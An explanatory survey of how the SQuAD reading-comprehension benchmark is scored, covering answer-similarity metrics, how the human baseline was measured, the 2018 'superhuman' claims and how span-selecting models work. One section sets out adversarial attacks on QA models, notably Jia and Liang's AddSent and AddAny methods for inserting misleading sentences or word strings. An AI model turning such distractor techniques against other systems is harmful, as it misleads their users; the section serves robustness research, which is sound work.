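A year earlier, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, had labeled pairs of SQuAD answers in a different way. They paired up the answers that different crowdworkers had given to the same question, so both answers in a pair came from people. Two of the researchers labeled each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. There were three labels:

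- Dissimilar, such as "power steering" and "air conditioning".
- Approximately similar, where one answer is less detailed, such as "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley".
- Equivalent, such as "UV" and "ultraviolet".

Of the 942 pairs, 566 had no words in common. In a cleaned copy with 939 pairs, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022, *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*) counted 56.7 percent as dissimilar, 30.7 percent as approximately similar and 12.7 percent as equivalent. These shares don't describe SQuAD as a whole, because Risch and colleagues chose a sample with many differing answers.

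Semantic answer similarity (SAS) feeds the two answers being compared into a language model trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The model returns a score, where 1 means the answers have the same meaning. For a question about how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the passage contains both "40,000" and "tens of thousands". F1 between the two is 0, SAS is 0.55, and the human judgment works out to 0.50.

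To compare measures, Risch and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measure and the human labels, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. On pairs that share some words, F1 reached 0.60 and SAS 0.75. On pairs that share none, F1 is always 0 and gives no way to distinguish them, while SAS reached 0.56. The two human labelers' scores correlated at only 0.61 on those pairs, so SAS was close to the most one could expect.

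Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus checked these results with rank correlations and found that SAS still beat F1. But on pairs without shared words, SAS no longer beat the other language-model measures that Risch and colleagues had tested. They also found that SAS made errors a word-counting script would never make, such as giving "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

BEM is better suited to SQuAD than SAS because it takes the question as input and distinguishes the reference answer from the one being scored. When Bulian and colleagues removed that distinction by making BEM symmetric, its agreement with the raters on the test pairs fell from 89.7 to 84.6 percent.

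### The case for the simple measures

Exact match and F1 are still widely used despite these results. Li and colleagues examined 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and 12 used one or the other. The common arguments for these measures are that they take little computation, are reproducible, are hard to game, and are good enough to rank systems correctly.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus timed the measures on about 3,600 answer pairs on an ordinary four-core computer. The word-overlap measures took about ten seconds and SAS about ten minutes. At that rate, scoring a system on all 10,570 SQuAD development questions, with three references each, would take a minute and a half by word overlap and an hour and a half with SAS. A researcher who tests new versions of a system several times a day would notice the difference on a laptop, but a faster computer would remove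 most of it. Computing time was a stronger reason to prefer word overlap in 2016 than it is now, at least over small models like BEM.

Reproducibility is a stronger argument for word overlap. Two groups that run the same script on the same answers get the same score, and they can check it by hand. With a learned measure, they also need the same version of the model, and the score may depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the answers. Even F1 is reproducible only if everyone cleans up the answers in the same way. Bulian and colleagues report an F1 of 0.14 for a long answer about Warsaw's plant life, but the official script gives 0.17 because it first removes two instances of "the".

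Because F1 includes precision, a system gains little by copying out the whole passage. A 120-word passage scored against a one-word reference would get about 0.02. But F1 does reward hedging. If a passage contains "Poland, Hungary" and a system can't tell which of the two is the answer, picking one gets it 0.5 on average. Answering "Poland, Hungary" gets it 0.67 every time, although it has not answered the question. Exact match gives no credit for this, which is a good reason to report both scores.

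The idea that a crude measure can rank systems well is older than SQuAD. In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues tested it on 37,927 answers that human judges had marked in a question-answering competition. Their program removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and calculated recall against an answer key. It agreed with the judges on 93 to 95 percent of the answers, but a program that rejected every answer would have agreed on 85 percent, because 85 percent were wrong.

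The ranking was more convincing. Breck and colleagues compared the order in which their program and the judges put the 41 competing entries, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The program's ranking of the 41 entries had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking by three judges, so it reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs. A single human judge's ranking had a tau of 0.956, or about 18 reversed pairs. The program had some advantage, however, because the person who wrote the answer key had seen the competitors' answers. SQuAD's crowdworkers, by contrast, marked the reference answers before any system had answered.

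On the text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open-ended questions about local knowledge, word-overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgment when used to compare whole systems. Language-model judges were consistently better at scoring single answers. *CUS-QA* attributes the high correlation to the many answers that are names, which leave little room for rewording. The same is true of much of SQuAD, where about half of the answers are names, dates or numbers.

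The argument depends on systems copying their answers from the passage. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on four later datasets, where language models wrote answers in their own words. The correlation with human judgment was only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, compared with 0.85 for the best language-model judge.

The best test on SQuAD itself comes from Bulian and colleagues, who scored three systems on the full development set. In the human row, an answer counts as right if it matches a reference exactly or if raters found it equivalent to one.

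| Measure | BiDAF | XLNet | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.6 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| F1 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| BEM | 84.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Human raters | 83.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

All four measures rank the systems in the same order. Three systems are too few to prove much, but the result fits what Breck and colleagues found. F1 also comes within about two and a half points of the human score each time, although it often misjudges individual answers. Some of its errors probably cancel out, because the partial credit for wrong answers offsets the credit that right answers lose.

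The simple measures are worse at showing how good the systems are and how far apart they are. Luke gets 10.2 percent of the questions wrong by exact match but only 3.2 percent by human judgment, so about two thirds of its apparent errors are acceptable answers. About 40 percent of BiDAF's are. Exact match therefore puts the gap between the two systems at 18 points, when by human judgment it is closer to 13.5.

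Luke and XLNet ranked first and second on the SQuAD leaderboard when Bulian and colleagues wrote their paper. Luke leads by 1.2 points on exact match and 0.8 on F1. Human raters put it ahead by 0.09 points, well inside the margin of error of about 0.2 on each score. BEM, a trained matcher, gives Luke a lead of 1.0, which exaggerates the difference almost as much as exact match does. When two systems are this close, neither word overlap nor a trained matcher can replace having people read the answers.

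## Annotator agreement and the human baseline

SQuAD's human baseline is calculated with the same script that scores systems. For version 1.1, it is an EM of 82.3 and an F1 of 91.2. These numbers measure annotator agreement, meaning how often people who mark the answer to the same question pick the same words, rather than performance on a separate test. They are lower than the scores people would get in a like-for-like comparison with a system.

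### How Stanford calculated the human score

Each development and test question has at least three recorded answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second as a system's prediction and scored it against the others, usually two.

| Questions | Human EM | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, development set | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Version 1.0, test set | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Version 1.1, test set | 82.3 | 91.2 |

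On version 1.0, the human exact-match score was 3.3 points lower on the test set than on the development set. The Stanford group's own program did about equally well on both, scoring 40.4 on the test set and 40.0 on the development set. If the questions were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap much larger than one point. The workers are a likelier cause. Each one marked answers for a whole article, so one careless worker could lower the scores on 2 percent of the test questions.

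The human exact match (EM) score rose by 5.3 points between versions 1.0 and 1.1, although Wang and Jiang's neural network scored about the same on both. The light clean-up for version 1.1 probably fixed errors in the recorded answers that had lowered mainly the human score.

Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to inessential words that one worker included and another left out, such as "movement of the" before "monsoon trough". They give no count, but the scores are consistent with this explanation. On version 1.1, the 17.7 percent of human answers that failed exact match still had an average F1 of about 0.5, so many of them shared wording with a reference.

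The scores by type of answer also suggest that people lost most of their points over where an answer begins and ends, and few because they misread the passage. On the development set, human F1 was 95.4 for names of people and 94.1 for places, but 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. The limits of a name are obvious, while a clause can be a few words longer or shorter and still be right. Human scores also stayed level however much the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage, whereas the Stanford program did worse as the difference grew.

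### Why the score understates people

The script compares a system's answer with all of a question's references. The person's answer is itself one of those references, so the script compares it only with the others.

For example, the question about what Luther felt he had made of Christ has three different recorded answers. The human answer is one of these and is scored only against the other two, so its exact match (EM) score is 0 whichever one is chosen. A system is scored against all three, so it gets an EM of 1 for giving any of them. On F1, a person who answers "jailer" gets 0.5 because the answer shares one word with "jailer and hangman", while a system with the same answer gets 1.

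An invented example gives an idea of the size. Suppose that six workers in ten highlight "gravity" as the answer to some question, that the other four highlight "under gravity", and that they choose independently. A system that answers "gravity" has a 0.6 chance of matching any one reference. Its chance of matching at least one is

with two references: 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

with three references: 1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 0.94

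The extra reference is worth ten points, and the answer has not changed.

People also vary in what they highlight. A worker picked at random answers "under gravity" four times in ten, and then has only a 0.4 chance of matching each reference. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can settle on the commoner wording every time. In the same invented example, the chances of an exact match are:

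| | Against two references | Against three references |
|---|---|---|
| Worker picked at random | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| System that always answers "gravity" | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Under SQuAD's rules the worker gets the 0.76 and the system gets the 0.94, although every answer either of them gives is right.

Human EM was 82.3 against two references, and a third would put it somewhere between 82.3 and 92.6. The upper limit assumes that every match is independent and equally likely. The lower limit assumes that the workers were unanimous on 82.3 percent of the questions and all gave different answers to the rest. The real figure is below the upper limit because workers agree almost completely on some questions and hardly at all on others, and an extra reference changes little in either case. Still, the number of references clearly matters. The LUKE model lost almost eight points of F1 when Bulian and colleagues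 scored it against a single reference.

Rajpurkar and colleagues accepted in 2018 that their earlier method probably underestimates people, on the ground that it tests a single person's answer.

### Other ways to measure people

Other groups' estimates of human F1 on SQuAD range from well below to well above Stanford's 90.5. The lowest is in *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a similar dataset about CNN news stories. Four English speakers answered 1,000 SQuAD development questions and scored an F1 of 80.7 and an EM of 65.0.

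The scoring method is a likelier reason than poor reading. Trischler and colleagues scored their volunteers only against what they call the second group of crowdsourced answers. If that means one answer per question, a volunteer had only one answer to match. Trischler and colleagues mention that "1996" and "in 1996" are equally good answers, yet the pair fails exact match and gets an F1 of 0.67 by the official formula (they put it at 0.5).

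*NewsQA: A Machine Comprehension Dataset* measured human performance on SQuAD again in order to compare the two datasets. The paper's neural network, BARB, had an F1 of 70.9 on the SQuAD development questions, 9.8 points behind the paper's volunteers. On *NewsQA* it was 19.8 points behind the same people, which the paper took as evidence that *NewsQA* is harder for machines. That conclusion is reasonable, because testing the same people in the same way on both datasets is the better design. But with Stanford's human score, the gap on SQuAD would have doubled to 19.6 points, and the two datasets would have looked about equally hard.

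BARB also did better than the volunteers on the SQuAD questions that Trischler and colleagues had labeled as ambiguous or lacking the necessary information. These questions had no clearly right answer, so BARB probably gained from having learned which words SQuAD's workers tended to highlight.

Miller and colleagues argued that crowdworkers don't know the usual style of SQuAD answers, such as how much detail to include, and get no feedback. So the graduate students and postdocs among them took the test themselves after practicing. Each answered 500 questions from the training set and compared the results with the recorded answers. They then answered about 1,000 development questions, using the same interface as the crowdworkers, and their average F1 was 95.1.

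This is 3.9 points above the version 1.1 baseline. Some of the gain must come from practice and some from care, since these were researchers with a stake in the result. Some may also come from the reference answers, because none of them was the researchers' own and so none had to be held back. The design doesn't separate these causes, and a sample of 1,000 questions leaves an uncertainty of about a point either way. The result is still the fairest comparison available for SQuAD 1.1, because systems also learn from the training set before they are tested.

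For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new crowdworkers to answer every development and test question, and they changed the method in three respects:

- They suggested a minute per question instead of 24 seconds, and paid $10.50 an hour instead of $9.
- They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question.
- They took the most common answer as the human one. In a tie, an answer beat a blank and a short answer beat a long one.

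Human performance on the version 2.0 test set was 86.9 EM and 89.5 F1. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 82.3 and 91.2 for version 1.1, because about half of the test questions in version 2.0 have no answer in the passage. Correctly leaving such a question blank earns full marks on both measures, which is why the gap between EM and F1 is only 2.6 points in version 2.0, compared with 8.9 in version 1.1.

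Voting removes many careless individual errors. For example, if five workers each had an independent 80 percent chance of giving the right answer, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time. The 2018 score is a harder standard for a machine to beat than the 2016 score because it measures a small group's vote rather than one worker's answers.

### January 2018

By the end of 2017, the best systems were close to the human EM on version 1.1. On the leaderboard that Stanford publishes, an entry from Microsoft dated 17 December has an EM of 82.136, against 82.304 for people. The next two strong entries passed it:

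| | Date on the leaderboard | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | 88.607 |

Both companies claimed to be first. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an announcement on Alibaba's own news site, dates the company's score to 11 January and specifies that it is for exact match. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story from 15 January, reported that Microsoft's result became final a day after Alibaba's. So Microsoft's entry is earlier, although Alibaba had its result first. Microsoft (2018) announced on 16 January that its system answered questions about a document "as well as a human", a more modest claim than Alibaba's. Microsoft later described R-NET as the first system to match people on SQuAD.

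News outlets went further. Newsweek's headline on 15 January, which Boyd cites in a radio essay, was "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". CNN reported the next day that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Fortune reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, but the score comes from the 9,533 questions in the test set.

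Microsoft's exact-match score beat the human baseline by 0.35 points, or 33 questions, and Alibaba's beat it by 0.14 points, or 13 questions. On a test of this size, chance alone can move a score of about 82 by 0.8 points in either direction. The human score had moved by 5.3 points when Stanford cleaned the data.

Corrections came quickly. On 15 January Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about machine understanding, wrote that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages, in a post that The Next Web reproduced. James Vincent of The Verge interviewed SQuAD's makers for an article that Downes.ca reprints in full. Percy Liang told him that even reading exercises for elementary school are harder, because they ask why somebody did something or what would have happened otherwise. Rajpurkar still thought the result deserved some credit. He said that before SQuAD, nobody could have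 been certain that computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia.

*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking organization Full Fact, examines the human baseline. In one example, a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". Because "Edinburgh" shares no words with the other answers, the worker who wrote it would score 0, while a system that gave the same answer would get full marks. Full Fact also calculated that the workers earned about six cents an answer. By contrast, when IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it faced two former champions competing for a million-dollar prize.

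SQuAD's makers share the blame for people reading too much into its human baseline. In the summary of their first paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the human F1 of 86.8 with their own program's 51.0 to show how much room there was for improvement, and Stanford's leaderboard has "Human Performance" as its top row. That layout invited reporters to conclude that a system with a higher score had outperformed humans. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, blamed the media and corporate publicity. He told The Verge that the Stanford group had measured human performance "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

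### What the systems had beaten

The two January entries, from Microsoft and Alibaba, beat the human baseline on exact match, which measured how often one hurried crowdworker highlighted exactly the same words as at least one of, usually, two others. Both trailed that worker by more than 2.6 points on F1. When the systems missed an exact match, their answers were further off than the human ones, with an average F1 of 0.34 for Microsoft's system and 0.35 for Alibaba's, compared with 0.50 for people.

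Both entries were also ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained networks. Microsoft's single network had an EM of 79.9 and Alibaba's had 80.4, both below the human score. Stanford later combined its workers' answers in a similar way for SQuAD 2.0, by taking a vote, but the January 2018 comparison was between several networks and a single worker.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined claims that systems outperform humans at natural language understanding (NLU), with SQuAD as one of their two main cases. By then, the best systems' exact match (EM) scores exceeded the human score by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. Tedeschi and colleagues object that NLU researchers estimate the human score casually and then treat it as established, whereas Deep Blue had to play chess against Garry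 Kasparov.

Some of their objections don't apply to SQuAD. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests, people often answered only a sample of the questions that systems had to answer in full. Stanford's human score covers the whole of SQuAD's test set. Three others do apply:

- Stanford scored an arbitrary worker against two others, which probably lowers the result.
- The pay was low, so the workers had little reason to do their best. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on SQuAD by paying more and changing nothing else.
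- A system can pick up accidental patterns that link the training questions to the test questions, and so be right without good evidence. A person who sees only the passage can't.

Proposed improvements to human baselines include training and motivating the people who set them, reporting who those people were and what they earned, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the score. SQuAD already publishes the individual answers for its development set.

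Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models of the time were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite without better experiments. This is more cautious than necessary for SQuAD, because Miller and colleagues had already run something close to such an experiment. Their human F1 score of 95.1 makes it possible to estimate when systems caught up with careful readers. The table compares four human F1 scores with the dates on Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1.

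| Human F1 | Who answered | First leaderboard entry with a higher F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7 | four English speakers | January 2017 |
| 86.8 | crowdworkers, version 1.0 | November 2017 |
| 91.2 | crowdworkers, version 1.1 | September 2018 |
| 95.1 | researchers, after practice | April 2020 |

The dates are more than three years apart. None is January 2018, because the systems that made the news that month had passed people only on exact match. The comparison is rough because the 80.7 and the 95.1 come from samples of the development set, while the systems' scores are for the test set.

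XLNet reached an F1 of 95.1 in May 2019, LUKE reached 95.4 in April 2020, and LG's ANNA reached 95.7, the best score on the leaderboard, in July 2021. The researchers' own score is uncertain by about a point, so all three systems are level with it. By about 2019, systems had therefore matched careful, practiced readers on short factual questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Miller and colleagues found that people kept far more of their lead over systems on other kinds of text, such as product reviews.

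## How a model picks a span, and how far word matching takes it

The systems that caught up with human readers on SQuAD scored every word in the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then copied out the span they chose rather than writing an answer of their own. A high score on SQuAD therefore shows that a system often finds the right place in a passage, but not that it has understood the text. From 2017 on, researchers tested how the systems found that place, and showed that many questions could be answered easily by matching words in the question to words in the passage. The systems of the time relied heavily on this matching.

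### Choosing a start and an end

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, discuss a SQuAD question that asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives the dates 1677–1683 for Krasinski Palace, 1677–1696 for Wilanow Palace and 1688–1692 for the church.

A network that selects spans turns each word of the passage into a list of numbers, which reflects the word, its neighbors and the question. From each list it computes two scores, one for the word as the start of the answer and one for the word as the end. A function called softmax then turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

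P(word *i* is the start) = exp(start score of *i*) / sum over all words *j* of exp(start score of *j*)

The end scores go through the same function. Suppose the network arrives at these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Word in the passage | Starts the answer | Ends the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1677 (Krasinski Palace) | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1683 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1677 (Wilanow Palace) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
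| 1696 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1688 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1692 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The score of a span is the probability of its first word as a start multiplied by the probability of its last word as an end, and the network returns the span with the highest product. The end can't come before the start. The three best spans are:

- 1688 to 1692: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36
- Wilanow's 1677 to 1692: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
- Wilanow's 1677 to 1696: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

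The network gets the answer right, but its runner-up is nonsense, a long stretch of text that begins with the palace's date and ends with the church's. This can happen whenever a network chooses the start and the end separately. FastQA, the network that Weissenborn and colleagues built, avoids most of it by computing the end probabilities again for each start it considers:

P(span from *s* to *e*) = P(start = *s*) × P(end = *e*, given start = *s*)

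If the answer starts at Wilanow's 1677, the network can now give most of the end probability to 1696 and almost none to 1692.

Scoring words also takes much less computation than scoring spans. A passage of 120 words has 7,260 spans, but a network that treats starts and ends separately needs only 240 scores. FastQA needs 720 when it considers the five most likely starts, because it recomputes the end scores for each one.

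Training makes the crowdworker's answer more probable by lowering −log P(correct span). In the example this quantity is 1.02, and it would fall to 0.62 if the probability of the correct span rose from 0.36 to 0.54.

For their own program in 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford instead used software to divide each sentence into grammatical phrases. The program ranked those phrases with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted clues. This shortened the list of candidates, but only 77.3 percent of the right answers in the development set are such phrases, so the program could never have got the rest exactly right.

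The program used about 180 million very specific clues. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", one clue is that the question contains "cause" and "under" appears near the candidate answer in the passage. Another is that the question contains "fall" and the candidate contains "gravity". Many of the pairs the program learned from the training questions did not help it answer others. Its F1 was 91.7 on the training questions and 51.0 on the development set.

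The SQuAD paper's logistic regression model chose the right sentence 79.3 percent of the time, but its answer matched a reference answer exactly only about 40 percent of the time. Even in the right sentence, it chose the wrong words about half the time. A cruder program, which looked for the sentence with the most words and word pairs in common with the question and then picked a phrase by a similar count, had an F1 of only 20. Shared words can lead a program to the right sentence, but it needs other information to pick the answer within it.

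### A phrase of the right type near the question's words

Weissenborn and colleagues proposed that the missing element is mostly the type of answer. Under their rule, the answer should be of the type the question asks for, such as a time for "when", and should be close to words from the question. A person can follow this rule in the St. Kazimierz example without knowing what the passage is about, because the question asks for a time and the time closest to "St. Kazimierz Church" is 1688–1692.

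They first built the rule into a network almost literally. The network extracts the words in the question that show the answer type, such as "who", "how many" or the "year" in "what year did". It compares them with every span of up to ten words and the five words on either side of it. It also measures how many of the question's words appear within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. The span's final score is its type score plus its context score. The network's F1 on the development set was 56.2, about five points higher than that of logistic regression with its 180 million clues.

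FastQA is less literal and does not have the rule written into it. It processes the passage in both directions with a recurrent network, which goes through the words one at a time and keeps a running summary, so it can take word order into account. Weissenborn and colleagues built the model in stages and measured the effect of each addition.

| System | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 20.2 | 13.2 |
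| Logistic regression | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| The rule as a network | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Plain recurrent network | 58.2 | 48.7 |
| With question words marked | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| With marks and weights | 74.9 | 65.5 |
| With spelling as well (FastQA) | 76.3 | 67.6 |

Marking the passage words that also occur in the question added 13.6 points of F1. The mark is a single digit attached to each word in the passage, 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 if it doesn't. Without it, the plain network receives the question only after processing the passage, so it must keep track of everything that someone might ask about. The mark lets it concentrate on the parts of the passage that resemble the question.

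The weights refine the same idea by giving more importance to question words that are rare in the passage. In its simplest form, the weight of a word is

weight = times the word occurs in the question / times it occurs in the passage

A question word that occurs once in the passage gets a weight of 1, and one that occurs four times gets 0.25 each time. FastQA uses a softer version that also gives some weight to related words, such as synonyms. On their own, these weights raised the plain network's F1 by 15.6 points, slightly more than the marks did. The other additions raised F1 by at most about two points each.

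Most other systems of the time had an elaborate component that compared every word of the question with every word of the passage. When Weissenborn and colleagues added one to FastQA, the F1 rose by about two points. They found no kind of question on which the larger network was better, and it ran at about half the speed. On the SQuAD test set, FastQA scored 77.1 and the larger network scored 78.9. The best single network on the leaderboard at the end of December 2016 had 77.9.

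They also checked FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and 35 of 55 errors came from simply applying it. For example, FastQA answered incorrectly when asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage mentions the record high of July 8, 1905 just before the record low of January 6, 1913, so both dates are close to very similar words. FastQA failed on another question because it did not connect "Launch Operations Center" with the passage's abbreviation, "LOC".

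The 35 errors are better evidence of how FastQA picks a span than the 44 correct answers, because a careful reader would not make those errors. The correct answers don't show which method the network used, since the answer is usually a phrase of the right type near the question's words, and a careful reader would return it too. Both samples are small, though, and either share could be off by about ten points.

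Most of the 44 correctly answered questions required no more than the rule, which fits how SQuAD was made, since the people who wrote its questions had the passage in view. But the rule alone is far from enough, and a network built directly on it got 43.8 percent of the questions exactly right. Weissenborn and colleagues concluded from the remaining gap of about 20 points of F1 that a system also needs some way to combine the meanings of words in order.

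### One added sentence

If a system relies on shared words, a sentence that shares words with the question but answers something else should be able to mislead it. Jia and Liang (2017) tested this on SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. One passage, about the quarterback Peyton Manning, mentions that John Elway held an earlier age record, having won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF networks correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

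The added sentence is about a different person, a different number and a different game, so it doesn't contradict the right answer. Jia and Liang produced such sentences in four steps, with a method they call AddSent:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "Super Bowl" becomes "Champ Bowl" and 38 becomes 37.
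2. The program picks an invented answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang chose one for each of 26 types in advance, and for people it is always Jeff Dean.
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the altered question and the invented answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers correct the statement independently, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that do answer the question.

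The third step often produces an odd sentence. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", picks "Central Park" as the answer, and produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The sentence is absurd, but it is grammatical and has the same form as a true answer.

Up to five corrected sentences can remain for each question. AddSent tries each one on the system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Jia and Liang also tested a milder variant, AddOneSent, which adds one of these sentences at random without running the system. They tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions from the development set, and had not used 12 of those systems while developing the method.

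| | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Best system under AddSent | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human scores use the majority answer from three crowdworkers per question. People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, mostly because it keeps the worst of up to five results for each question, and one group in five will sometimes make a mistake. AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison, and there people lost 3.4 points while the systems lost an average of almost 29.

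Systems and people also made different kinds of mistakes. When a system changed a right answer to a wrong one, it chose words from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. People did so 27.3 percent of the time, so most of their mistakes had nothing to do with the added sentence.

Jia and Liang also found that the questions the systems still answered correctly shared more wording with the original passage. For the combined BiDAF system, 41.5 percent of these questions shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0 percent of those it now got wrong. The questions still answered correctly were also shorter. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, so the sentence it adds no longer resembles a short question but still shares most of its words with a long one. Both patterns would be expected if the systems chose the sentence that looked most like the question.

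Another error came from choosing the start and end of the answer separately, as BiDAF does. The system sometimes placed only the end in the added sentence, and returned everything from the start to that point. In 5 percent of its failures, a single BiDAF network gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any in the development set.

A more extreme method, AddAny, adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and keeps swapping them, using the system's own probabilities to choose replacements, until the answer is wrong. This cut the average F1 of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. AddAny is a weaker test of reading than AddSent because its strings don't resemble real text and each is fitted to one system. Strings made for one system usually left the others with an F1 of 45 to 60.

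Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. The SQuAD systems kept treating a sentence as an answer even after a change made it about something else. Image-recognition systems had become known for the opposite problem, in which changes too small for people to notice altered their classifications.

Arguably, nothing in SQuAD had taught the systems otherwise. An ordinary Wikipedia paragraph seldom contains a near-copy of the answering sentence about another person in another game, so a network could ignore the difference with little penalty in training. Jia and Liang tested this by training a BiDAF network on passages with added sentences. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage and replaced the usual invented answers with others, such as Charles Babbage for Jeff Dean. The F1 fell to 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a network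 without the extra training. The retrained network had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names.

Their results are strong evidence that the systems of 2017 did not check whether a matching sentence was about the right person, number or event. They also show that SQuAD scores did not reveal this, since a system could score well without such a check.

### Removing the passage or the question

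A more serious criticism of a reading test is that a system may do well when given only the question or only the passage. This can happen if questions give away their own answers, or if one phrase in the passage is obviously the kind of thing people ask about. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested several datasets for this by removing either the passage or the question.

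For SQuAD they used QANet, then among the best on the leaderboard. To remove the question, they assigned questions to passages at random but kept each passage with its right answer. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered among them the answers to all the questions about the original passage. The right span was still there to select, but the text around it was meaningless.

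| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD. In Who-did-What, the system has to supply a name missing from a news item. On the verb questions of the Children's Book Test, the network did slightly better without the story than with it. Kaushik and Lipton found something similar in bAbI, a collection of 20 artificial reasoning tasks. On 14 of them, a network without the real question still got more than half of the answers right.

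SQuAD comes out much better, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. Part of the difference is the format. Who-did-What offers 3.5 names on average, so guessing gets about 29 percent, while SQuAD has thousands of spans to choose from. But SQuAD's scores are low even allowing for this, since QANet without the passage did no better than random guessing, which has an F1 of about 4.

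The score of 14.8 without the question probably reflects the question writers' habits. Passages have 4.6 questions on average, so a system that knew exactly which phrases the writers had asked about, but not which question it was answering, would be right a little over a fifth of the time. QANet's exact match without the question was 10.9, about half of that. It had learned something about which phrases writers tend to ask about, such as names and dates, but this contributes little to the full system's score.

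Kaushik and Lipton's results don't conflict with those of Jia and Liang. Word matching needs both the question and the passage, so a system that did nothing else would also do much worse if either were removed. The removal test shows that systems couldn't score well on SQuAD without using the text, but not whether they understood it or just looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the question. FastQA's errors and the Jeff Dean sentences are evidence that the systems of 2017 relied on word matching.

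### Distracting text and current language models

Those systems were small networks trained mainly on SQuAD. Today's language models learn from far more text and write their answers instead of selecting a span. Research on what distracts them has grown quickly because they now often work from long collections of search results and documents. The results from 2026 vary a good deal with the kind of distracting text.

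Unrelated text does limited harm on SQuAD. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the part of the passage that contains the answer, preceded by more and more text from other SQuAD passages. As the total grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's exact match on 200 questions fell from 63.5 to 57.0, a loss of 13 answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, adding unrelated text in the same way lowered the score from 57.5 to 30.5. The starting score on SQuAD is low partly because exact match penalizes a model that words its answer freely, so the changes matter more here than the scores themselves.

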